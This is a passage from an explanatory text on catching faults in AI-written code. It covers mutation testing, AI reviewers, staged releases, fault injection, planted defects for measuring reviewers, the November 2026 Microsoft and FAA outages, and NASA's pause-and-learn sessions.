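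AI models can produce faults of a chosen kind. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a written concern, in this case past privacy bugs. One model adds a similar fault to a piece of code, creating a "mutant". If the existing tests miss the fault, another step checks whether the mutant behaves the same as the original, and a model then writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant. From 10,795 classes (units of code) in Meta's apps, the system made 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed. It judged that 4,660 of them behaved differently from the original code, and it produced 571 new tests.

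In trials on Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers accepted 73% of the proposed tests and judged 36% relevant to privacy. The acceptance rate suggests that engineers found the tests useful, but it doesn't measure how many real bugs the tests will stop. Of the 571 tests, 277 covered no new lines of code, so a team that judged tests only by coverage would have discarded them. A payment team could use the same method with "customers pay twice" as the concern.

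Tests can reach a high score, at least for small programs. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports scores of about 89% on two collections of small Java functions after undetected mutants were fed back to the model that wrote the tests. The tests have to run on every mutant, so if the payment tests take 20 seconds, 60 mutants take 20 minutes. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes running mutation testing incrementally while the agent is still working, so the agent can improve the tests before it opens a pull request.

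Mutation scores measure whether tests detect changes to the current code, which is a serious weakness when that code is already wrong. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, assembled 6,066 faulty AI-written programs, had AI models write tests for them, and selected sets of tests with the highest available mutation score. These tests made 32% of the faulty programs behave differently from a correct one but reported only 1 to 2% of the faults. The inputs were often good enough to expose a fault, but the expected results were wrong. Sets of tests chosen for coverage did about the same.

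These faults were unusually hard to detect. The researchers had discarded more than half of the faulty programs because almost any test would expose them, then kept only the hardest one for each task. Even so, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), a replication study, reports a similar result. The scores tracked bug detection when models wrote tests from correct code, but not when they wrote them from faulty code. After the payment agent's change, tests that require a new reference number for every attempt would raise the mutation score.

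Becker and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using the old code as the reference. When an engineer at Meta submits a risky change, a model reads its title, summary and code and lists ways it could go wrong. The model turns each risk into a mutant of the old code and writes a test that passes on the old code and fails on the mutant. The system then runs these tests on the new code. If a test fails, the change has altered some behaviour, and somebody has to decide whether that was intended.

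This suits the payment change because the old code prevented double charges, even though nobody had written that rule down. If asked what could go wrong with faster retries, a model might well list double charges. A test for that risk would pass on the old code and fail on the agent's version, provided the stand-in could take a payment without responding.

The difficulty is the number of false alarms. The researchers examined 22,126 generated tests. After AI and rule-based filters had cut the load on human checkers by about 70%, they contacted engineers about 41 suspicious changes. The engineers confirmed eight bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. The other messages took them a few minutes each, which is worthwhile at that volume but would be less so if every change produced a message, since reviewers already approve by reflex when small requests keep arriving.

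### Adversarial review by a separate model

In adversarial review, a team gives a model the finished change and asks it to find ways to make the code fail. The reviewing model should also get the original instruction and the surrounding code, because the coding agent's description of the change may repeat the agent's misunderstanding. The reviewing model returns a list of suspected faults, ideally each with a failing test that demonstrates it, because a person can judge a failing test much more easily than a written description.

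Anthropic looked back at bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before production and missed the rest. Catching a third is still a substantial gain, because these bugs had got past engineers whom the company describes as among the best in the world at building such systems.

The figure comes from Anthropic, which sells the reviewer, and the analysis started from bugs already known to matter. Anthropic doesn't report the number of false alarms, so it's unclear how often an engineer would have picked out the important warning from the others. The developers Zhong and colleagues studied didn't use most of the AI reviewers' suggestions.

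Adding a second AI reviewer helps less than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two reviewers both accept something false:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the reviewers' individual error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. In Anthropic's analysis, a code reviewer misses two-thirds of serious bugs. With two such reviewers, 44% of the bugs would get past both if their errors were independent, 50% if the correlation were 0.26, and 52% if it were 0.36. If each reviewer missed only half the bugs, 34% would get past both, even at the higher correlation. Making reviewers more accurate may therefore help more than making their errors less correlated.

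The two correlations come from experiments in which Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge factual claims. One method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity gave an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. Another method gave a slightly higher share across families than within them. The numbers may differ for code review, because a reviewer can also run the program.

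The same researchers offer a way to expose some errors without knowing the right answer. A team could ask the reviewer separately whether two opposite statements are true, for example that the new retry code can charge a customer twice and that it can't. A reviewer that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a reviewer that mistakenly judges the code safe both times will pass this check.

A team can also run the review more than once. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, a second AI review of the same code, done without seeing the first review's results, found a problem the first had missed. One extra finding in one project is weak evidence, but running another review costs little.

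### What a staged release can detect

A staged release can expose problems in production that nobody simulated, even when a change has been thoroughly tested. The team should pick the first 1% of customers at random and compare their measurements with everyone else's over the same period, so that it doesn't mistake an outage at the processor for a fault in the new code.

A trial with no failures rules out only faults that are common enough to have shown up. If each request fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance is 5% when pn ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. The "rule of three" therefore takes 3/n as an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence, because if the true rate were higher, a trial with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

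| Requests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a one-in-100,000 fault causes no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 37% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5% |

The shop handles 100,000 charges a day, so a 1% trial takes ten days to reach 10,000. Even if none of those fail, the true failure rate could still be just under 0.03%, or almost 30 failures a day after full release.

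The double-charge fault is more common than that, affecting about one charge in a thousand. A 1% trial has a 63% chance of producing at least one double charge on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. The team in the example waited one day and probably had a double charge in its data. But it was monitoring the rate of failed payments, and the rule of three applies only to failures that the team counts.

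The choice of measurement therefore matters as much as the size of the trial. The processor fails to answer about five charges a day in the trial group, and chance can move that number between roughly one and ten, so nobody would notice one more. No order should have two successful charges, so the service could automatically return to the old version the first time one does.

Failures also tend to come in bursts, which breaks the assumption of independence. Most unanswered charges occur when the processor is having trouble. A trial over a quiet weekend could handle thousands of charges without a single slow spell, and so provide almost no evidence about how the new code behaves in one. The team should keep the trial running until it has included the conditions the change is meant to handle, which for faster retries means at least one period when the processor was slow.

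A fault that affects one charge in 100,000 would hit about one customer a day after full release. Ruling it out with 95% confidence takes 300,000 charges without a failure, which is 300 days of a 1% trial or three days of all the shop's traffic. No team would wait 300 days to release a change to its retry code, so finding faults that rare before release requires tests that make rare events common, such as a simulated payment processor that takes the money but sends no response on a quarter of all attempts.

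## Planting faults to test running systems and reviewers

A simulated processor reproduces only the failures programmed into it, and a staged release tests a change only under the conditions of the few days it lasts. If the card processor had answered every request that month, the payment agent's change would not have charged anyone twice. The fault would have gone unnoticed until the processor next failed to answer, perhaps long after the team had stopped watching for problems. Some teams therefore keep testing after release by deliberately causing failures. They can also test reviewers by putting a known defect into a change and seeing whether anyone notices it.

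### Two outages in November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and many other Microsoft services failed for customers around the world. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a consultant's summary of the official findings.

In its final incident report, Microsoft (2026) blames a Windows defect that had been present without causing trouble. The defect affected only the configuration that Exchange Online, the company's email service, used on its gateway servers, which handle incoming traffic. It caused a disruption when planned maintenance had taken some servers out of service, Teams traffic had moved onto the same gateways, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

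Earlier accounts differ. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* reports Microsoft's first explanation, that a network capacity upgrade introduced the fault and a later network change exposed it. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes the preliminary report, which traced the defect to a July software update and attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14%, to an unrelated issue the day before. The final report deserves the most weight, although it is a company's investigation of itself.

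The preliminary report explains more about why nobody found the defect. Microsoft had released the July update gradually over several weeks and seen no problems, and the update then ran worldwide for more than three months. The company's load tests missed the defect because they used older, weaker machines. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reported that the fault was a form of lock contention, in which many processes wait for the same locked resource, and that it was worse on newer machines with more processing cores. The laboratory's mix of traffic also differed from real traffic.

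To see how such a failure spreads, suppose 100 servers share a load that would fully occupy 65 of them, and a server locks up once it is more than 80% busy. With 14 servers out of service, the other 86 are about 76% busy. If five more fail, the remaining 81 pass the 80% mark and all of them can lock up. If all 100 had been in service at the start, it would have taken 19 failures to pass that mark. At Microsoft, the system that moves customers away from failed servers kept adding load to the healthy ones, and within two hours more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding.

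Recovery was also slow. Engineers took about three hours after the first major alert to establish that servers were disappearing and that overall traffic had not grown. Servers they returned to service failed again as soon as traffic reached them. Woodruff (2026) points out in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that the usual ways of undoing a bad change did not help because the change was months old.

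The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted nearly all departures. This affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to Reuters' *L3Harris blames router ‘incompatibility’ in US ground stop* (2026). The problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026) reported that instability spread across 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports, and that traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. The FAA described roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which destabilised its ageing equipment. The network stabilised after the contractor, L3Harris, blocked two sites, including a radio facility in Arkansas where it had been installing a new router.

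The parties still disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse when it switched a circuit from copper wire to fibre. It says the problem surfaced despite "years of exhaustive technical analysis, testing and qualification" (quoted in Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). Hewlett Packard Enterprise replied that its device, which L3Harris had installed, worked exactly as configured. On 1 December the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee that the preliminary root cause was a "bad installation" (ABC News, 2026, *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*).

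If L3Harris is right, the incompatibility already existed but had no effect until the circuit changed. The triggering fault was new if Bedford is right, but an older weakness still let one site disrupt most of the country. Roda notes that the FAA's backup communications ran on the same network as the main ones.

Nobody has linked either outage to AI. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with its failure, and officials did not connect the ground stop to an AI planning system that the FAA had extended nationwide three days earlier. The outages are evidence about dormant faults in large systems generally, but they don't show whether AI-written changes contain more of them. Woodruff argues that if faults like these survive established review and testing, producing changes faster than people can read them will let more through. That is plausible, but the outages don't test it.

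### Running a fault-injection experiment

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure under controlled conditions to see how a system responds. Many engineers call it chaos engineering when it is done on live services. For the payment service, an experiment could test what happens to an order when the processor takes the money but its response gets lost.

1. Define normal behaviour. The team chooses measurements that matter to customers and notes their usual range, such as completed orders per minute. It adds a rule that no order may have two successful charges.
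2. Predict the effect. Before starting, someone writes down that the service will retry and that each order will end with exactly one charge. Without a written prediction, people can easily persuade themselves afterwards that an odd result was what they expected.
3. Limit the blast radius. No customer should pay twice for the sake of an experiment, so the team places 200 test orders with the company's own cards. It sets a limit of ten minutes and an automatic stop if real orders start to fail.
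4. Inject the fault. A small program between the service and the processor forwards every request, but for 100 of the test orders it discards the answer to the first attempt. The other 100 orders go through untouched, for comparison.
5. Measure. With the old code, all 200 orders end with one charge. With the agent's code, the 100 affected orders have two.
6. Restore. The team removes the program, refunds the test charges, checks that no retries are still waiting in a queue, and confirms that the measurements have returned to their usual range.

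The team then discusses the result, including anything that surprised people even though the prediction held.

For the first step, Netflix's engineers measured how many videos customers started per second, as Basiri and colleagues explained in *Chaos Engineering* (2016). Server load would be a worse measure, because it can look normal while customers see only error messages. The payment team made a similar mistake when it watched only the rate of failed payments.

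An experiment like this overlaps with the earlier tests that used a simulated processor, but it runs on the real machines, settings and connections. It might reveal that the real processor discards a reference number after a day, so a retry from a long-delayed queue charges the customer again. The simulated processor would do that only if somebody already knew about the behavior and included it.

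The experiment is also worth repeating when the payment code hasn't changed, because the processor, the network and the machines will have changed. But a team can't try every combination of conditions. Ten conditions, such as a maintenance window or a traffic peak, form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. It took three conditions at once, plus the defect, to cause Microsoft's outage. It is practical to start with combinations that already occur in ordinary operation, as the one behind Microsoft's outage did, and to use the same kind of hardware as the live service.

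The barriers meant to contain an experiment may have dormant faults. Microsoft had divided its gateways into separate capacity units, and the gaps between them should have kept a failure from spreading, but a separate issue stopped them from doing so. An engineer who trusted those gaps and deliberately overloaded one unit could have caused the outage the experiment was meant to prevent. Teams should test the stop switch and the barriers with artificial traffic at a quiet hour before relying on them.

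### Practising recovery at Netflix and Google

Netflix began planting failures after it moved its service onto servers rented from Amazon, any of which could fail without warning. Around 2010 its engineers built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when people are at their desks to fix any problems. Developers who know that any server may shut down have a strong reason to write software that keeps running when one does. Netflix later added Chaos Kong, an exercise that simulates the loss of an entire Amazon region.

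In September 2015 one of those regions had a real and serious failure. Netflix reported only a brief dip in availability there and credited its Chaos Kong exercises. This is a company's account of its own success, without a comparable company that had skipped the exercises. Most published evidence for fault injection is of this kind. The case for fault injection rests more on the individual weaknesses that experiments uncover, which engineers can verify and repair, than on any measured fall in outages.

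Google has run disaster exercises called DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing) since 2006. Kripa Krishnan, who led the programme, described it in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012). For several days a year, teams respond to scenarios such as an earthquake that cuts off the company's headquarters. People in other offices have to take over without the colleagues they would normally call. The exercise tests the software, whether the written instructions are correct, and whether those left in charge have the authority they need.

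Google's engineers also found that a service can be too dependable. Chubby, an internal system that coordinates many others, failed so rarely that teams built products that couldn't work without it. According to Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), its engineers now take Chubby down on purpose in any quarter when it has exceeded its reliability target. The planned outage exposes hidden dependencies while people who can restore the service are standing by.

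Both November outages involved problems that a recovery exercise might have exposed. Switching to the FAA's backup communications during a simulated network failure would probably have revealed that the backup used the same network. Microsoft's engineers could have practised returning servers to a system already short of capacity, which is a different task from restarting one server under normal load.

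Practice has a further use for AI-written code, because an engineer on call may have to repair a service whose code no person has read closely. If the payment team spends an hour each month restoring the service from a planted failure, the engineers learn how retries work and where the reference number comes from. They also find out, before a real failure affects customers, whether they can roll back a change, stop the coding agents from making more, and list the affected customers.

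### Why reviewers miss rare faults

Reviewers also help keep faults out, and they can fail in a predictable way. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated one cause in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects, somewhat like luggage X-rays.

| Share of pictures containing a tool | Share of tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
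| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

People who seldom found a tool gave up searching sooner and answered "nothing there" more readily, even though the tools were no harder to see when they were rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known results to the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancers are rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in those images, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers.

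Some of the laboratory effect comes from haste. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct an answer they had just given, the extra misses largely disappeared. In later experiments by Wolfe's group, though, people still often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves. A short delay between approving and merging code would at least give reviewers the same chance to withdraw a reflexive approval.

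Reading code is a different task from scanning a picture, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to code review. But the same mechanism could well affect code reviewers. A reviewer who has approved 200 sound changes in a row has learned that looking harder rarely turns up a fault. As coding agents improve, a smaller share of changes should contain serious faults, and each remaining fault may then be more likely to get past the reviewer.

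Fewer faults would still be better overall, even if reviewers missed a larger share of them. If 100 of every 1,000 changes were faulty and reviewers missed 16% of those, 16 faults would get through. If only 10 were faulty and reviewers missed 30%, three would get through. But a team in the second situation might wrongly conclude that its reviewers are careful and remove its other checks.

### What airports learned from planted threats

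Airport security has the same problem and responded by planting targets. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners see a message that the threat was artificial if they press the alarm button, or that they missed it if they don't. This gives them practice and feedback during ordinary work, and it lets managers measure detection, which they couldn't do from real threats alone because those are far too rare.

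Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) studied whether the results could be used to assess individual screeners. They advised combining large amounts of data and using a large, representative library of threats, because the difficulty of an image depends on the object, its angle and the clutter around it. A screener who is shown three awkwardly rotated knives in a month will look worse than a colleague who is shown three obvious guns.

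There is much less evidence that the planted images improve detection of real threats. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US government testers had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, years after American airports adopted threat image projection. Those tests covered searches of passengers as well as bags, so they don't isolate the effect of the images, but they show that planted images aren't enough to keep screening reliable.

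Laboratory work suggests that people miss targets more often when targets are rare, and that practice may help. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of reducing misses, and most failed. One that worked was a short burst of practice with common targets and feedback after each answer. People then stayed more alert during a long stretch in which targets were rare.

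For a software team, planting an occasional defect may therefore do more to measure reviewers' performance than to keep them alert. The payment team makes 50 changes a day. If about one in a hundred has a serious fault and the team plants one more a day, still only about 3% of the changes reviewers see are faulty. A 15-minute warm-up before review might sharpen their attention more. Reviewers would check ten small changes, half of them faulty, and get the answers immediately. Nobody knows yet whether that would work for code.

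### Estimating how many defects remain

Planted defects also make it possible to estimate how many real defects reviewers haven't found. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the method in the early 1970s. It uses the same reasoning as the fish-counting estimate of missing log entries.

A team plants S defects, and reviewers find s of them along with n real defects. If planted and real defects are equally easy to find, the share found should be about the same in both groups:

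s/S ≈ n/N, and therefore N ≈ nS/s

Suppose the payment team plants 20 defects over a month, and reviewers find 12 of them and 30 real ones. The total number of real defects is then N ≈ 30 × 20 / 12 = 50, so about 20 real defects remain unfound.

Even if the assumption holds, that estimate is imprecise. Finding 12 of 20 planted defects is consistent with a true detection rate of about 36% to 81% (95% confidence interval), so the total could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 83. Planting more defects narrows the range, but people have to spend time writing and reviewing them.

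The assumption itself matters more. The table keeps the 30 real defects found and varies the rate at which reviewers actually find real ones.

| True detection rate for real defects | Real defects in total | Still unfound |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 38 | about 8 |
| 60%, as for planted ones | 50 | 20 |
| 40% | 75 | 45 |
| 20% | 150 | 120 |

The formula gives 50 in every row because it uses only the rate at which reviewers find planted defects. If the team plants obvious mistakes, reviewers find most of them and the estimate is reassuringly low.

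Research on automated tests gives mixed evidence about how well artificial faults match real ones. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found that faults planted by hand were harder for tests to detect than real faults, which would make the estimate too high. The small mechanical edits used in mutation testing were a closer match. Just and colleagues (2014) examined 357 real faults in five open-source programs and found that about 73% had a counterpart among these edits, meaning that tests able to detect the edit could also detect the real fault. Both studies concern tests, and a person reading code may find different faults easy to detect.

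A set of planted defects can easily leave out faults like the payment one. Every line works as written, and only someone who knows why the reference number must stay the same would see the error. A reviewer could find all 20 swapped comparisons and missing checks and still approve the payment fault.

A team can test the assumption in two ways. It can plant faults from its own past incidents, adapted to new code, and compare how often reviewers find these with how often they find invented faults. It can also count the real defects that surface after the review. Suppose reviewers found 60% of the planted faults and 30 real defects, so the formula predicts 20 unfound defects. If 35 surface over the next six months, there were at least 65 real defects, and the reviewers found at most 46% of them. The team should then plant harder faults and rate the review as less effective. If few defects surface,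 that is weaker evidence, because others may still be undiscovered.

### Consent, trust and planted faults that escape

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested Linux's reviewers without telling them. Using invented identities, they emailed maintainers patches that appeared to fix something small but contained a hidden security flaw, to see whether an attacker could get one into the kernel this way. They said they stepped in before any flawed patch could be merged. The university's ethics board had judged that the work was not human-subjects research.

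The maintainers disagreed. They had given their time, much of it unpaid, to assess contributions that the senders knew to be bad. The conflict escalated in April 2021, when another member of the same research group sent patches that looked useless or wrong. Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote that the community "does not appreciate being experimented on", and banned contributions from the university. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

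Since nobody could be sure which of the university's patches were honest, kernel developers re-reviewed 435 of its earlier contributions. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board published the results in May 2021. Developers had rejected or ignored all the invalid patches sent under the false names. They had accepted one patch that was meant to be faulty, but it was valid because its author had misunderstood how that part of the kernel works.

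The harm therefore came from the loss of trust, not from an escaped flaw. However, the board's check also found that 39 of the 435 contributions were incorrect and still needed fixing, although the great majority of the university's work appeared to be in good faith. Experienced maintainers had already approved these contributions, 9% of which were incorrect, and no one looked at them again until after a public scandal.

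A company can avoid the central mistake by asking reviewers first. They can agree to planted faults without knowing when they will appear, just as airport screeners know about the artificial guns. They should also know who will see the results. If managers use the scores in appraisals, reviewers have a reason to look specifically for planted faults or to flag every harmless oddity, and the scores no longer measure ordinary review. Reporting results for the whole team avoids most of this. It also gives a larger sample, since one reviewer might see only two planted faults a month.

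Planted faults can create a new kind of complacency, in which a reviewer who spots something alarming assumes it is another drill and doesn't pursue it. To prevent this, the person running the exercise should reveal each planted fault as soon as the reviewer has decided, and treat every report as real until then.

The riskiest moment comes when a reviewer approves a change with a planted fault in it. Someone outside the review should keep a list of all such changes, and the code platform should block them from merging even if a reviewer approves them. Reviewers must not be able to see the list, but investigators need it later, so it belongs in the audit trail. The team should delete the faulty branch afterwards, because other people may copy from it, as may coding agents, which read existing code for patterns to follow.

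Even with these precautions, some faults are too dangerous to plant near live code. The payment team could test reviewers on a fault that charges customers twice by planting it in a copy of the repository that has no route to production. Reviewers might then guess that it is an exercise, which would make the measurement less reliable, but that is better than risking real double charges.

### Results for AI-written code

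No organisation appears to have published results from regularly planting faults in AI-written changes to see how many its own reviewers catch. The closest work comes from laboratories. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors then reviewed the code, and so did CriticGPT, a model trained to find errors. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported more problems that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent problems than the model did alone.

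Those reviewers were hired for the task and judged short, separate pieces of code. They had no colleagues waiting for their reviews, no knowledge of a particular business and no responsibility for the consequences. The models are also more than two years old. The experiment is good evidence that planted faults can measure how well people review AI-written code, but it is a poor basis for estimating the miss rate in any real company.

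Companies have reasons to keep their miss rates private, since customers, regulators and attackers would all be interested in them. But companies could use them internally to learn what ordinary quality figures can't show. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, for example, the steady rate of reversals could mean that reviewers had learned which changes were safe to pass quickly, or that faults were accumulating unnoticed. If the firm had planted 20 comparable defects a month from the start, a fall in the number detected from 14 to 7 would have pointed to accumulating faults well before customers or heavy use exposed them.

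## How a pause-and-learn session works

Planted faults measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant. Nobody on the payment team had thought that an agent might move the reference number, although its members collectively knew enough to see the danger. A pause-and-learn session brings a team like this together for about an hour, while its members can still change the result.

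### From Army exercises to spacecraft

The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1980s. After an exercise, the people who took part discuss what they planned, what happened, why, and what to do next. RealKM's *Lessons Learned Part 5* explains that those who experienced an event understand it best and should discuss it with the next one in mind. Kelly, who served in the Army from 1989 to 2010, recalls using the method "for everything". Soldiers held informal reviews on the spot to correct problems, and formal ones after events or training sessions.

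NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center adopted the method after the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. That August, the accident board concluded that NASA "has not demonstrated the characteristics of a learning organization". *Enhancing NASA's Performance as a Learning Organization* (Day and Rogers, 2013) describes such an organisation as one that retains what it knows, shares it, and knows more after each activity.

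Ed Rogers had arrived at Goddard three months before the board reported, to manage the centre's knowledge. Until then, NASA had relied mostly on databases and other tools to capture what its workers knew. In *The Knowledge Management Journey*, Rogers recalls that busy engineers saw little value in meetings designed to extract their knowledge, but a lot in exchanging it with their peers. The after-action review suited them better, except for its timing. Most NASA projects last years, and some more than a decade. A review at the end would be "almost meaningless" for early design decisions, because the people who made them may have left by then.

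Rogers therefore moved the review to milestones during the project. He also renamed it so that engineers would see it as made for Goddard. Some of the first sessions were for the boards that assessed proposals for weather-satellite instruments, and the other boards drew practical advice from one board's difficulties. Barbara Fillip, who ran the practice for Goddard's flight projects, reported in a NASA journal (2015) that Goddard had held more than 90 sessions by the end of 2014, including 24 that year.

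Coding agents create the same problem on a much shorter timescale. The payment agent took 19 minutes from instruction to summary, and then its session ended. If the team reviewed the agent's work once a quarter, they would be looking back over about 3,000 changes.

### Inside a Goddard session

Goddard holds a session soon after a milestone, such as a major test or a design review. KMWorld's *Project teams and KM* (2018) also lists key decision points, failures and near misses as occasions for a session. Holding the session promptly matters because people forget details and reinterpret their decisions once they know the outcome.

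The facilitator comes from outside the project but knows enough about Goddard's work to follow the discussion. Rogers explains in a 2006 talk, *PBMA Pause and Learn Video Nuggets Transcript*, that an outsider has no personal stake in who was right and that this arrangement spares the team any preparation. Before the session, the facilitator meets the team leader to identify the main issues and decide whom to invite. According to *Mapping Lessons Learned to Improve Contextual Learning at NASA*, by Rogers and Fillip, a standard session has 10 to 20 participants from one project team, lasts 90 minutes and covers four or five topics. A session with 15 people takes about 22 hours of working time in total.

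The participants should be the people who did the work, including hands-on technicians. They discuss what happened, what went well, what didn't, and what they could have done differently. A project about to enter a new phase may spend more time on what to do differently from now on.

NASA's *After Action Review (Pause and Learn)*, a short guide, stays closer to the Army's version. The facilitator divides the event into separate activities and asks what was supposed to happen in each. The team then agrees on what happened before discussing why it differed from the plan. This order is useful because people often start explaining a problem before they have agreed on the facts. Asking about the plan can also expose a gap in it. The payment engineer could have answered that retries were supposed to be faster, but the written task contained nothing about what retries must never do.

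Everyone speaks as an equal, whatever their rank. The team leader sends the invitation and explains the purpose, then lets others start the conversation. Goddard advises against inviting managers from higher levels, and sometimes the team meets without its own leader. Nobody takes down names or records the meeting, because Rogers warns that once there is a report or a camera, "you get a different kind of meeting". The facilitator may probe an answer but shouldn't question anyone's judgement. By the end, participants should know how their colleagues saw the event, but they don't have to agree.

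Leaving names out of the notes gives only limited protection. Rogers and Fillip concede that it is usually still easy to work out who the main people in a project were.

After the session, Goddard's staff draw a knowledge map, a diagram of the main points and how they relate. Project leaders check it for errors and for wording that outsiders might misread. Higher management can add a note if it disagrees but can't change the map.

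At first the maps stayed with the team, because a lesson may make little sense to people who don't know the project. Goddard preferred to spread lessons through workshops, where listeners could ask questions. It later put most new maps into a collection open to everyone at NASA, which made some teams worry about who would read them. Volvo's truck business, which KMWorld also describes, filters lessons more strictly. Project teams first decide whether an issue affects anyone else. If it does, they log the cause, a proposed solution and the people who would need to act on it. A committee of senior project managers checks the log every two weeks.

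Without an arrangement like this, teams may write lessons down and never use them. Messer, a US Air Force major, found that after-action reports in the Air Force's transport command lost much of their value because of weaknesses in how the command standardised, shared, analysed and applied them. CBS News' *Learning in the Thick of It* tells of a manufacturing executive who read the review of a failed project that had stumbled twice before, and found the team "discovering" the same mistakes again.

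When key members of one team couldn't attend a session, Goddard tried to replace the discussion with individual interviews, but this soon failed. Fillip concluded that people need to hear one another's accounts to correct misunderstandings. An outside consultant once ran a more structured version that produced specific recommendations but took two full days, which Fillip considers unrealistic for most project teams.

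### What one satellite team learned from another

In March 2012, Goddard used the method to pass experience from one satellite project to the next. The Suomi NPP weather and climate satellite had recently gone into orbit, and another team was building JPSS-1, a near copy with the same instruments. The JPSS-1 manager, Bryan Fafaul, wanted to learn as much as possible from the Suomi NPP team (Fillip, 2013, *Project Knowledge in the Moment*).

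The Suomi NPP staff sat at an inner table and talked about their work, while the JPSS-1 staff listened from an outer ring. The speakers had prepared points on what went well and what could be better, and the JPSS-1 managers passed these to Rogers's office so he could steer the discussion towards what their team needed. The sessions covered assembling and testing the satellite, launching it, and bringing it into service.

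Some of the advice was simple. Countdown rehearsals had proved very valuable, so JPSS-1 should hold them too. The launch site worked differently from what the team was used to, so people should settle who would do what before they got there.

The most specific lesson concerned contamination, a risk for sensitive instruments. Suomi NPP had several overlapping plans for preventing it, which led to confusion, last-minute changes and some avoidable contamination. In response, the JPSS-1 team developed a single strong plan and made the government's contamination-control staff responsible for it.

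Each team could have a sensible contamination plan, and the problem would appear only when people compared the plans. Similarly, the payment engineer, the agent's tests and the processor each followed a reasonable rule about retries, but the rules were incompatible.

This account comes from the office that ran the sessions, and nobody can know how JPSS-1 would have fared without them. But it shows a discussion leading to a definite change while the project still had time to make it. The JPSS-1 team also kept up the practice, setting aside an hour at its next quarterly meeting for project learning, including a discussion of why people in organisations stay silent.

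### How it differs from other reviews

Software teams already have several ways of examining their work, and a pause-and-learn session can look like one more meeting of the same kind.

| Practice | When | Main question | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Before a merge | Is this change good enough to accept? | Comments, then approval or refusal |
| Incident post-mortem | After a failure | Why did this happen, and how can we prevent it? | Timeline, causes and repairs |
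| Premortem | Before work starts | Suppose the plan has failed. Why? | Possible causes and safeguards |
| Pause-and-learn session | At a milestone, while work continues | What did we expect, what happened, and what should we do next? | Shared lessons and changes to the remaining work |

In the payment example, a code review would have one person read 400 changed lines. A post-mortem would probably find the moved reference number, but only after about 300 customers had paid twice. A premortem, held before the engineer gave the instruction, might well have raised the danger of double charges, but it couldn't have examined the agent's decision to create a new number for each attempt, because the agent hadn't made it yet. A pause-and-learn session held during the staged release could examine that decision while almost all customers were still using the old code.

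In a premortem, a method devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, people explain a failure that has supposedly already happened. This makes them more comfortable about raising doubts, according to The Open University's *The pre-mortem mindset*. *Beyond Surviving*, a premortem kit from the Developer Success Lab, applies the method to a team's adoption of AI coding tools. Participants imagine that in twelve months "the patient has died", write down what that would mean for them, and work out what could have caused it. The kit doesn't examine any particular software change.

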